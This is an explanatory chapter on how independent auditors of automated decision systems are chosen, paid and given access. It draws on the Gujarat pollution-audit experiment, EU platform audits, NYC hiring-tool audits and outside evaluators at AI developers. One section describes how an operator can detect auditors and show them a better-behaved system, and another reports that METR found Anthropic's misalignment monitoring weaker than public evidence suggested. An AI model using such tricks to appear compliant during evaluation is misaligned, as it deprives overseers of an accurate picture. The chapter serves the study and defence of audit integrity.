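An auditor's independence has at least six parts, and an auditor can have some without the others. The table shows how the supplier of the fraud score could undermine each one.

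| Part | What to ask | What the supplier could do |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who chooses the auditor? | Pick a firm known for mild reports |
| Payment | Who pays, and can the result affect the fee? | Hold back part of the fee until it has seen the findings |
| Length of relationship | How long has the auditor worked for this client? | Keep the same friendly team for ten years |
| Other business | Does the auditor sell the client anything else, or hope to? | Hint at a large consulting contract next year |
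| Control of scope | Who decides what the auditor examines? | Ask only about differences between men and women, knowing that the score treats ill people badly |
| Control of publication | Who decides what outsiders can read? | Release a favourable summary and keep the rest secret |

HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from an outside consultancy, ORCAA. According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue controlled the scope and handled all public communication about the results. Anyone who wanted to read them had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

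Raji and colleagues argue that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a first-party one when the client chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor will examine and what it may see, and has to do little about the findings. The client can then steer the result at every stage, much as it could with its own staff. The argument doesn't cover every client-paid audit, since a law can fix the scope and require publication.

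Audited organisations commonly pay their own auditors. Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes, mostly American, and classed ten as third-party. In six of the ten, including those for organic food, children's products and company accounts, the organisation under audit selects and pays the auditor. All six require the auditor to hold some form of accreditation, but only two require auditor rotation. In the other four, which include nursing-home inspections, public officials conduct the audits.

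### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the figures. Plants paid an average of about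 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
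2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks. These visits are known as back-checks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

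The remaining plants kept the old system. Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

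The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14% in that range.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the overall difference, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

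The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Similarly, an honest audit of the fraud score would change little if nobody penalised the supplier for a bad result.

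Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, though these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for instance if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Which change deserves the credit

Every plant in the new system got the whole package of changes, so the 80% fall in false reports is their combined effect. The experiment does not separately estimate the effect of random assignment or of the central fund.

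There is some evidence that the other two changes had an effect. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at these plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old system. The timing suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but the researchers introduced it for all the auditors in the new system at once, so another change at the same time could explain the rise. The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Auditing firms with a recently back-checked client reported more accurately at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised that the colleges might visit those plants as well.

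The researchers could rule out that the new system simply attracted better auditors, because fifteen firms worked under both systems in the second year and reported more honestly at the plants in the new system. This also makes it unlikely that the higher fees helped just by giving firms more money to spend on their work, since they could have spent it at either kind of plant.

The researchers think the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional checks. An assigned auditor on a very low fee would still have a reason to skip measurements. A regulator who copied only the central fund should therefore not expect a similar result.

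Back-checks would also be harder to arrange for software than for pollution, which can be measured at a drain and compared with a legal limit. A second team could rerun an auditor's tests on the fraud score, or decide a sample of claims again, and compare the error rates. But two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether the supplier's definition of fraud is reasonable, so back-checks suit outcome monitoring better than they suit judgements about design.

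### Other business with the client

An auditor that hopes to sell a client other services has a further reason to please it. The best-known case is Enron, an American energy company that paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client probably contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion.

Raji and colleagues review the research on such cross-selling, most of which finds problems with it. Causholli and colleagues (2014) found lower-quality audits where clients were willing to buy other services from the auditor in future. Murphy and Sandino (2009) found that pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when they also sold the company other services. But another study found that cross-selling did not affect the quality of independent expert reports for companies facing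 a takeover, even though it could harm ordinary audits. It also suggested that auditors may lower their fees in the hope of winning other work, so banning cross-selling could make audits more expensive.

Vehicle-emissions tests show the effects of both cross-selling and client choice. Private testing stations that had more opportunities to sell drivers other services were more likely to pass cars that failed to meet the standard. Drivers were less likely to return to a station that had given them an unfavourable result, and those who could choose their inspector favoured lenient ones. Drivers want their cars to pass even though other people breathe the fumes. A supplier that pays for an audit of its fraud score is in a similar position, because claimants suffer most from the score's errors.

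### Familiarity and expertise

Auditors can grow too close to a client over time. In a study by Short and colleagues, factory auditors found slightly fewer violations when a team member had visited the factory before. Raji and colleagues cite research in which credit-rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with clients.

The evidence for changing auditors regularly as a remedy is mixed. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American accounting firms to rotate the partner in charge of each audit. Congress did not require companies to change the firms themselves, although three former chairmen of the country's financial regulator supported doing so. One study of partner rotation found few benefits, but companies corrected their published accounts more often in the two years after a change, which suggests that new partners notice old mistakes. In Gujarat, the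 three-year limit on auditing the same plant did not prevent widespread false reporting.

Rotation also loses the knowledge an auditor has built up. Suppose an auditor has 100 days a year for the fraud score and needs 40 of them in the first year to understand the data and the software. Over six years, a new auditor every year would leave 360 days for testing, while two auditors serving three years each would leave 520. Food inspectors face the same trade-off, since frequent visits can make them more expert but also expose them to social pressure and bribes. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where a client takes a long time to understand, as most automated decision systems probably do.

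### Four ways of choosing and paying

| Design | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The client chooses and pays | Simple, costs the public little, and lets the client find a specialist | The auditor may lose work if it is strict |
| A central fund pays | The client can't withhold the fee | If the client still chooses, it can shop for leniency, and someone must set the right fee |
| A regulator assigns the auditor | The client can't shop for leniency or dismiss a critic | The regulator needs staff who know which auditor suits which system, and may have favourites of its own |
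| An oversight board licenses auditors | A firm that does poor work can lose its right to audit | The client may still choose and pay, and the board must inspect actual audits |

Auditors usually defend being paid by their clients on the grounds that reputation and liability keep them honest. A large firm earns little from any one client compared with what it could lose if a false report came to light. Investors who relied on the report may also be able to sue.

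Duflo and colleagues partly accept the point about reputation. They expect it to work better in markets with a few large firms. They also found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat. But they think recent American history shows that even a very concentrated market cannot keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, and its reputation did not prevent the Enron failure. A reputation for accuracy is also worth less if customers prefer leniency.

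Liability for poor audits protects investors better than it protects benefits claimants. An investor knows that she relied on audited accounts when she bought shares, and she can calculate her loss, whereas a claimant may never learn that anyone audited the score used in her case, let alone that the audit was poor.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which can decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. According to Raji and colleagues, auditors whom the board could inspect produced better audits than those it could not. The auditors it could not inspect were mainly auditors of foreign companies, so other differences between countries may explain part of the gap.

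Raji and colleagues want a similar board for AI, which could decide on auditor rotation, discipline auditors and stop them selling other services to their clients. They also see benefits in a central fund, or in letting a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor. These designs can work together, as assignment, central payment and checks did in Gujarat. A board that only licensed auditors would add little, because Gujarat already certified its auditors but hardly looked at their reports.

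Choosing an auditor is especially difficult for public agencies. If the ministry responsible for benefits assigned the auditor of the benefits agency's score, it would be deciding who reviews its own work. A public audit office that reports to parliament would be better placed to choose.

### Europe's platform audits

Many current rules, including New York City's for hiring tools, have the audited company choose and pay its auditor. The European Union's Digital Services Act does the same for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must commission an independent audit at least once a year under Article 37. These include Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit were added in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. These services mostly control what people see and which posts are removed, rather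 than who gets a loan, but their auditors also have to examine complex software that somebody else built.

The Act avoids some of the weaknesses that Raji and colleagues describe. It sets the scope of the audit, gives the auditor a right to relevant data and makes the company publish the report, with some redactions. The company still chooses and pays the auditor. EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* explains that the company must also check the auditor's abilities and independence itself. The European Commission's detailed rules let auditors use subcontractors, such as algorithm specialists, who must also meet the independence conditions.

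Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 Digital Services Act (DSA) audits (Albert 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel 2025) found that the auditors often narrowed the scope set by law. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law, so EY used Meta's own definitions of vague terms such as "promptly". In its audit of YouTube, EY declined to give any opinion or assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of the algorithms.

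*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Act bans advertising based on profiling to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram judged this by the age users had given. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had confirmed the platform could tell minors from adults, but published no accuracy figures. These platforms received favourable conclusions.

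TikTok's auditors, by contrast, admitted that they lacked the evidence to judge whether users' choices had properly changed its recommendations throughout the year, and TikTok received a worse result. If admitting an audit's limits hurts the client, auditors who want to keep their clients have a reason not to do it. But Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential parts may describe more thorough tests.

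Many auditors also gave no opinion on matters that the European Commission was already investigating. For Facebook, EY left out 14 provisions on these grounds. Holznagel finds no legal basis for the omissions. The auditors' industry group argues that the Commission may hold evidence the auditors have not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later reaches a different conclusion. If Albert is right, fear of liability discouraged auditors from giving opinions on the problems that most needed scrutiny, which weakens the industry's case for relying on liability.

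X, formerly Twitter, had a more critical auditor, the consultancy FTI, which gave opinions despite the Commission's investigation and found that X had not met some of its duties to assess and reduce risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusions on the obligations the Commission was investigating. Its opinions on the other obligations were all positive, some with comments, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

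Companies may have good reasons to change auditors, and some EU rules require it, so X's decision doesn't prove that it was looking for a more lenient auditor. But Article 37 lets a company replace an auditor that criticizes it, which the plants in Gujarat's new system could not do.

Across all the platforms, KPMG found that positive opinions on individual obligations rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These percentages exclude obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. KPMG sells such audits, but it also criticises their inconsistent descriptions of testing methods. Unless independent teams repeat a random sample of the tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat, outsiders can't tell whether the platforms improved or the auditors became easier to satisfy.

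Client-paid auditors sometimes criticise their clients. In the second round, in 2025, 19 of the 23 services in KPMG's analysis received a negative overall opinion, which can result from failing only a few obligations. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that, in the third round, FTI found that Pornhub had failed to protect minors for the second year in a row and rejected the site's reasons for not checking users' ages across all its pages.

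The European Commission began evaluating the Digital Services Act on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish by November 2027. Its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* names several provisions, including complaint handling and codes of conduct, but not audits.

### Standards for certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025, covers the competence of bodies that certify AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation manages its AI. It adds to the general requirements for certification bodies in an older standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2025). According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because the market for this certification is new.

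IEC (2025), the electrical standards organisation that publishes the standard jointly with ISO, classes this certification as a third-party activity. Accreditation bodies can use the standard as their criteria for checking certifiers, according to a note in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025). This brings the certification closest to the licensing design, although the client normally still chooses and pays the certifier.

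The certificate covers only the supplier's management system, so a certified supplier's fraud score could still treat unanswered letters as fraud.

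## Which outsiders, and what they must be able to see

To learn whether a certified supplier's fraud score flags ill people as suspects, someone has to examine the score or its results. Private audit firms, public audit offices and regulators with inspection powers could do this, as could researchers, journalists and campaign groups acting without an invitation. A private firm's work isn't strictly external oversight, but for many systems only private firms get internal access.

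| | Private audit firm | Public audit office | Regulator | Uninvited outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A contract, sometimes backed by a law | Public bodies and public money | The laws it enforces | Whatever they choose to study |
| Skill | Can hire specialists for a single job | Strong on records and controls | Strong on law, often short of technical staff | Varies widely, but may include knowledge of the people affected |
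| Access | What the client or the law allows | Broad rights to government files and staff | Can usually demand documents and inspect premises | Public information, information requests, volunteers and leaks |
| Independence | Weakest when the client chooses and pays | Usually reports to parliament | Good toward companies, less certain toward the state | No tie to the operator, though they need funders and readers |
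| Power to compel change | Little beyond the contract | Recommendations that parliament can take up | Orders and fines | Publicity and lawsuits |

### What each outsider does best

Several of these outsiders examined DUO's search for abuse of Dutch student grants in turn. In June 2023, journalists reported that nearly all the students whom lawyers were defending against DUO's accusations had a migration background. The figure was alarming, but these students were not a random sample. The accounting firm PwC then examined the checks from the inside, and in March 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination. In November 2024, the data protection authority found that DUO had broken the law, and the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

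The best argument for using a private firm is that it combines skill with confidential access. It can bring in a statistician for three weeks, and a supplier may show the firm designs it would never show a journalist. PwC could study DUO's selection criteria and procedures, while the journalists had to work from the lawyers' cases.

A public audit office can read government files without the agency's permission and can come back every year. In 2026, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that the police had never carried out the required privacy assessment for iTrechter. It needed this kind of access to discover the omission, which drivers could not have noticed themselves. But an audit office usually has no right to inspect a private bank, and a minister can ignore its recommendations if parliament allows it.

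Regulators have the most formal power of the four because they can order an operator to stop, but they often lack the staff to use it. Raji and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration largely relies on companies' own tests of medical AI, which use limited data from past cases. They also find that public inspections in other fields tend to start with a complaint or a sign of risk, because inspectors can't visit everyone. A regulator may therefore depend on other people to tell it where to look. *Addressing the regulatory gap* also casts doubt on the inspector's independence when one arm of the state inspects another's software.

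Uninvited outsiders can ask questions that official examiners have overlooked. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face-recognition software but for years did not measure how well it worked for different groups. According to Raji and colleagues, the institute began doing so after *Gender Shades*, an outside study of such software. Its large-scale tests then showed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

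Campaigners also exposed a problem with the British model that looks for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the Department for Work and Pensions' own fairness analysis through a freedom of information request. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the analysis had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The charity could publicise the result, but it could not rerun the analysis or order the department to change the model.

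### What auditors say blocks them

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Sasha Costanza-Chock and two co-authors, is a useful survey of the people who audit automated decision systems. The researchers identified 438 people at 189 organisations, received 152 responses and interviewed ten leading figures. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit. In the survey, second-party auditors include hired contractors, and third-party auditors include journalists and researchers who work uninvited. Twelve respondents had worked as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as third-party, and they could choose more than one label.

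Auditors said the two main obstacles were cost and organisations' reluctance to be audited. Several interviewees attributed this reluctance to fear of legal liability, since an audit may find discrimination that the company could then no longer claim it didn't know about.

Among second-party auditors, 58% lacked the access they needed to data or technical components, as did 50% of third-party auditors and none of the first-party auditors. The groups were very small, so the difference between 58% and 50% means little, but the contrast with first-party auditors is large. Of all the auditors, 42% could not get the reports of harm they needed and 40% could not get the system's outputs or decisions. An auditor can hardly monitor outcomes without these.

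Access did not ensure that organisations fixed the problems auditors found. About 65% of auditors said that organisations would not commit to fixing problems by a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that organisations never made. Publicity might have helped, since 89% of respondents agreed that companies act on ethical problems only under public pressure. But when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, only four supplied any audit results. Several said that confidentiality agreements prevented them. Half of the third-party auditors said they always disclosed their results, while some first- and second-party auditors often could not.

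The respondents came mostly from the United States, and only three were regulators, so the survey provides little evidence about inspectors with legal powers. It does suggest that the people who can see a system best are often the least free to describe it.

### Official audits and villagers' meetings in Indonesia

If access is scarce, a government could give it to a few official auditors or try to involve many members of the public. Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) compared versions of both approaches in a randomised experiment on more than 600 Indonesian village road projects.

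Before construction began, officials in some villages learned that the chance of a government audit of their project had risen from the usual 4% to 100%. In other villages, organisers encouraged more residents to attend the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some of those villages they also handed out anonymous comment forms. Independent engineers estimated what each finished road should have cost. Olken counted the difference between this estimate and the village's reported spending as missing money.

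Audits that were certain to happen reduced missing expenditure by eight percentage points, while wider participation had little effect on average. In an earlier working paper version, Olken explains that participation reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up three quarters of spending. A labourer knows whether he has been paid and has a personal reason to complain if he hasn't. He is less likely to know that the road contains less gravel than the accounts claim, and if he finds out, he bears the trouble of complaining while the whole village shares the benefit.

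Claimants are in much the same position. They notice when a payment stops, and a meeting with them might uncover unanswered calls or confusing letters, but it would probably not reveal that the agency investigates foreign-born claimants twice as often as others. The experiment supports sending in a skilled examiner with access to the accounts to find a fault like that.

Olken's study tested villagers' participation in meetings rather than expert investigation, so it does not show that journalists and researchers are ineffective. It also raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%, so it does not show what a slight increase would achieve, and a regulator with 1,000 systems can't promise to inspect them all. Finally, the engineers in the study could estimate what a road should cost, but no comparable estimate exists of how many honest people an agency may reasonably investigate.

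### Five levels of access

| What the outsider can see | Faults this can reveal | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs only: published figures, letters, decisions that volunteers share | Large differences between groups, obvious mistakes | The cause, and cases nobody reported |
| Answers to queries: scores for test cases | Direct use of a characteristic, erratic scores | How real claimants fare |
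| Records and logs of real cases | Error rates, untested updates, decisions made in two minutes | Events that nobody logged |
| The model and its training data | A bad target, skewed old records, unlawful inputs | What officials do with the score |
| Staff and premises | Pressure to follow the score, habits that contradict the manual | How often a problem occurs, unless the outsider also has the records |

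Suppose the benefits agency lets a researcher run test cases through its scoring model. She submits the same claim twice, changing only the country of birth, and gets the same score. The model apparently doesn't use birthplace directly, at least for claims like this one. But if foreign-born claimants move house more often and the model penalises changes of address, the agency may still investigate 8% of them and 4% of everyone else. She needs the case records to see that gap, and she needs to inspect the model to trace it to the address changes.

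Even this modest access is rare. A job applicant can sometimes try an online assessment, but the benefits agency has no public page that returns fraud scores, and sending it invented claims to test the system would look like fraud.

*Addressing the regulatory gap* describes access limited to queries as "black-box" access and considers it insufficient for third parties. The paper points out that researchers often depend on whatever an organisation chooses to offer, which is sometimes only documents. Researchers who studied how Austria's public employment service scored jobseekers worked this way.

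Journalists studying Rotterdam's welfare-fraud system got much further. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data, and in 2023 they published tests in which they changed a claimant's characteristics and recorded how the risk score changed. They showed, for example, that speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score. They could run the tests themselves, so the city could not choose which ones they ran.

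Auditors disagree about how much access they need. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 74% of all respondents, but only 38% of third-party auditors, rejected the view that a bias audit should look only at outcomes and ignore the code and methods. Third-party auditors may have learned to work with outcomes because they seldom get anything else. Outcome data may be enough to answer questions about outcomes. For example, an outsider who wants to know how many investigations found nothing needs the case records but does not need the source code.

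### When auditors see a better system than the public

An operator that knows it is being examined can behave better during the examination. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and switch on their full pollution controls. The same cars emitted far more pollution on the road. In 2017 the New York Times reported that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify city officials who were trying to catch its drivers and show those officials a false version of its app.

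The benefits agency's supplier could try something similar. It could recognise an auditor's account and answer her test cases with a more cautious version of the score. It could hand over a newer model than the one in use, or remove embarrassing cases from the sample. A manager could deceive her about the human step without any special software, by telling officials to read every file carefully during the week of her visit.

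More access makes such tricks harder but does not rule them out, because an auditor who has a copy of the model must still check that the agency uses the same one. She can run the recorded inputs from real cases through her copy and compare the results with the scores the agency acted on. Suppose a different version produced 5% of the agency's scores, and each of those differs from the score her copy gives. With 59 randomly chosen cases, she would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. If the other version produced only 1% of the scores, she would need 299 cases for the same chance.

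The cases must come from records the supplier can't edit, such as letters that claimants received, tribunal files and the bank's record of stopped payments. Even one confirmed mismatch between these records and the agency's logs justifies a closer look. For example, if the logs show no investigations on a date when 20 people received letters, the auditor knows that the logs are incomplete.

Deception also has practical limits. The supplier has to recognise the auditor, keep its false records consistent and rely on everyone involved to stay silent. Volkswagen's scheme was exposed after independent researchers measured exhaust from cars on ordinary roads. Test cases that look like real ones and unannounced visits deprive the supplier of the warning it needs, and a regulator can require both. An uninvited researcher may already look like an ordinary user, which is one of her few advantages over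 an official inspector.

### Legal threats and the right to data

Researchers who pose as ordinary users can get into legal trouble. A journalist interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* called the law the biggest barrier to the team's work, which involved collecting data from websites automatically. Websites' terms often forbid this, and the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes some unauthorised access to computers a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court found that research into algorithmic discrimination did not violate the Act, but the journalist still saw the law as a threat to the work.

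Companies can also bring civil claims. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, over research that used data from the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that it was about punishing the group for its speech. A small charity may struggle to pay its legal fees, even if it wins, against a large company that can afford to lose. Raji and colleagues list legal immunity among the protections lawmakers can give auditors. A useful immunity for uninvited researchers would protect careful testing in the public interest without excusing someone who publishes claimants' medical records.

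Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data instead of leaving them to collect it at their own risk. It applies to the large platforms and search engines that must also commission yearly audits, and it gives researchers two ways to get the data.

A researcher who wants data that is not public applies to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and be able to protect the data. Her project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to fundamental rights, or what platforms do about those risks. If the coordinator approves her, it sends the platform a request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information such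 as trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must suggest another way to provide what she needs, and the coordinator decides. Researchers have been able to use this process since October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

The other route covers data already public on a platform and is also open to researchers at non-profit organisations. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

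Neither route would help someone study the benefits agency's fraud score or a bank's lending model. *Addressing the regulatory gap* criticises the EU's AI Act for giving researchers and civil society no comparable access to high-risk systems. It also calls for journalists and non-governmental organisations to have more access under the Digital Services Act. The case for access is strong for public benefits, because claimants can't switch to another provider. Medical and housing records would need tighter protection than most social media posts, but approved researchers could work with them in a secure room and take out only statistics. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act already shows how a regulator, rather than the organisation under study, can decide who gets access.

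### Evaluators inside AI developers

In late 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators to their offices. The evaluators study the risks of advanced models rather than count wrong benefit decisions, but the arrangements are still a test of what outsiders can achieve with privileged access.

An evaluation from just before the new arrangements shows why access to internal material matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is based on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it removed nothing.

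Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Under the terms, Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

The first results show how much evidence redaction can still remove. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning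 threshold. Readers can see that METR disagrees with Anthropic about the threshold, but they can't fully check who is right.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from OpenAI, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. It may ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, and the full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

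Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This might keep misunderstandings out of print, but it also weakens one of the main benefits of talking to staff, which is that they may know things the records leave out. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers its access too limited for a credible embedded assessment.

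Under a term it has secured, Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Any outside examiner of a fraud score should ask for the same term. If the benefits agency refused to hand over its case records, the examiner could then at least tell claimants that nobody had been able to count the wrong decisions.

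## Outside oversight in practice: hiring tools, housing advertisements and loans

Even when an outside examiner has good access, somebody must still decide what she should measure and what happens if the organisation rejects her findings. New York City set the measure in a law on hiring software but gave employers a lot of room to interpret it. In two other American cases, over housing advertisements on Facebook and loans arranged by Upstart, the company under examination helped negotiate the terms.

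### New York City's bias audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). It took effect in July 2023, after the city postponed it twice. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the outcome.

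The city's rules require the auditor to report the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scores above the median. The auditor must then calculate the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The law doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy. It also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very poor ratio and go on using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

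The law relies on publicity instead. Job seekers are supposed to avoid employers with biased tools, which should push employers and suppliers toward fairer tools. This is hard for someone who needs work, because she would have to find the audit, understand it, and have another job to apply for.

The rules also largely leave it to the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). An auditor may even leave out certain periods of past data, as long as the report discloses this.

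### Employers decide whether the law applies to them

The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, a phrase the city defined narrowly. The law applies to an employer that relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Suppose two shops buy the same scoring software. One weights the score at 40%, and experience and an interview at 30% each. The other weights the score and experience at 30% each, and the interview at 40%. Only the first shop needs an audit, although an applicant could get the same low score from both and lose both jobs because of it, with no way of knowing the weights.

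For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). The researchers could not show that any employer had broken the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use an automated hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It may have sent notices by email, or posted its audit somewhere the students didn't look. It may have done an audit, disliked the result and kept it secret. The researchers call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

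Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year by Wright and colleagues' estimate. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit with a poor ratio could help somebody bring one. The employers that publish are therefore likely to be those with the best figures. In the 13 different audit reports that the students found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. That could mean that hiring tools in New York are mostly fair by this measure, or that employers with unfair ones have not published their audits.

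People who work under the law describe similar problems. Researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and their collaborators interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024). *Auditing Work* concludes that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool, and most companies considered their own tools exempt. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and suppliers. Some worried that the vague rules would let a dishonest auditor pick whichever data looked best.

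Part of the access problem arises because the law puts duties only on employers, most of which rent their tools from suppliers. An employer may be willing to pay for a thorough audit but unable to give the auditor the supplier's training data.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year searching for audits, because the city keeps no public collection of them. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies (the largest in the United States by revenue). According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although the law would not cover all such software.

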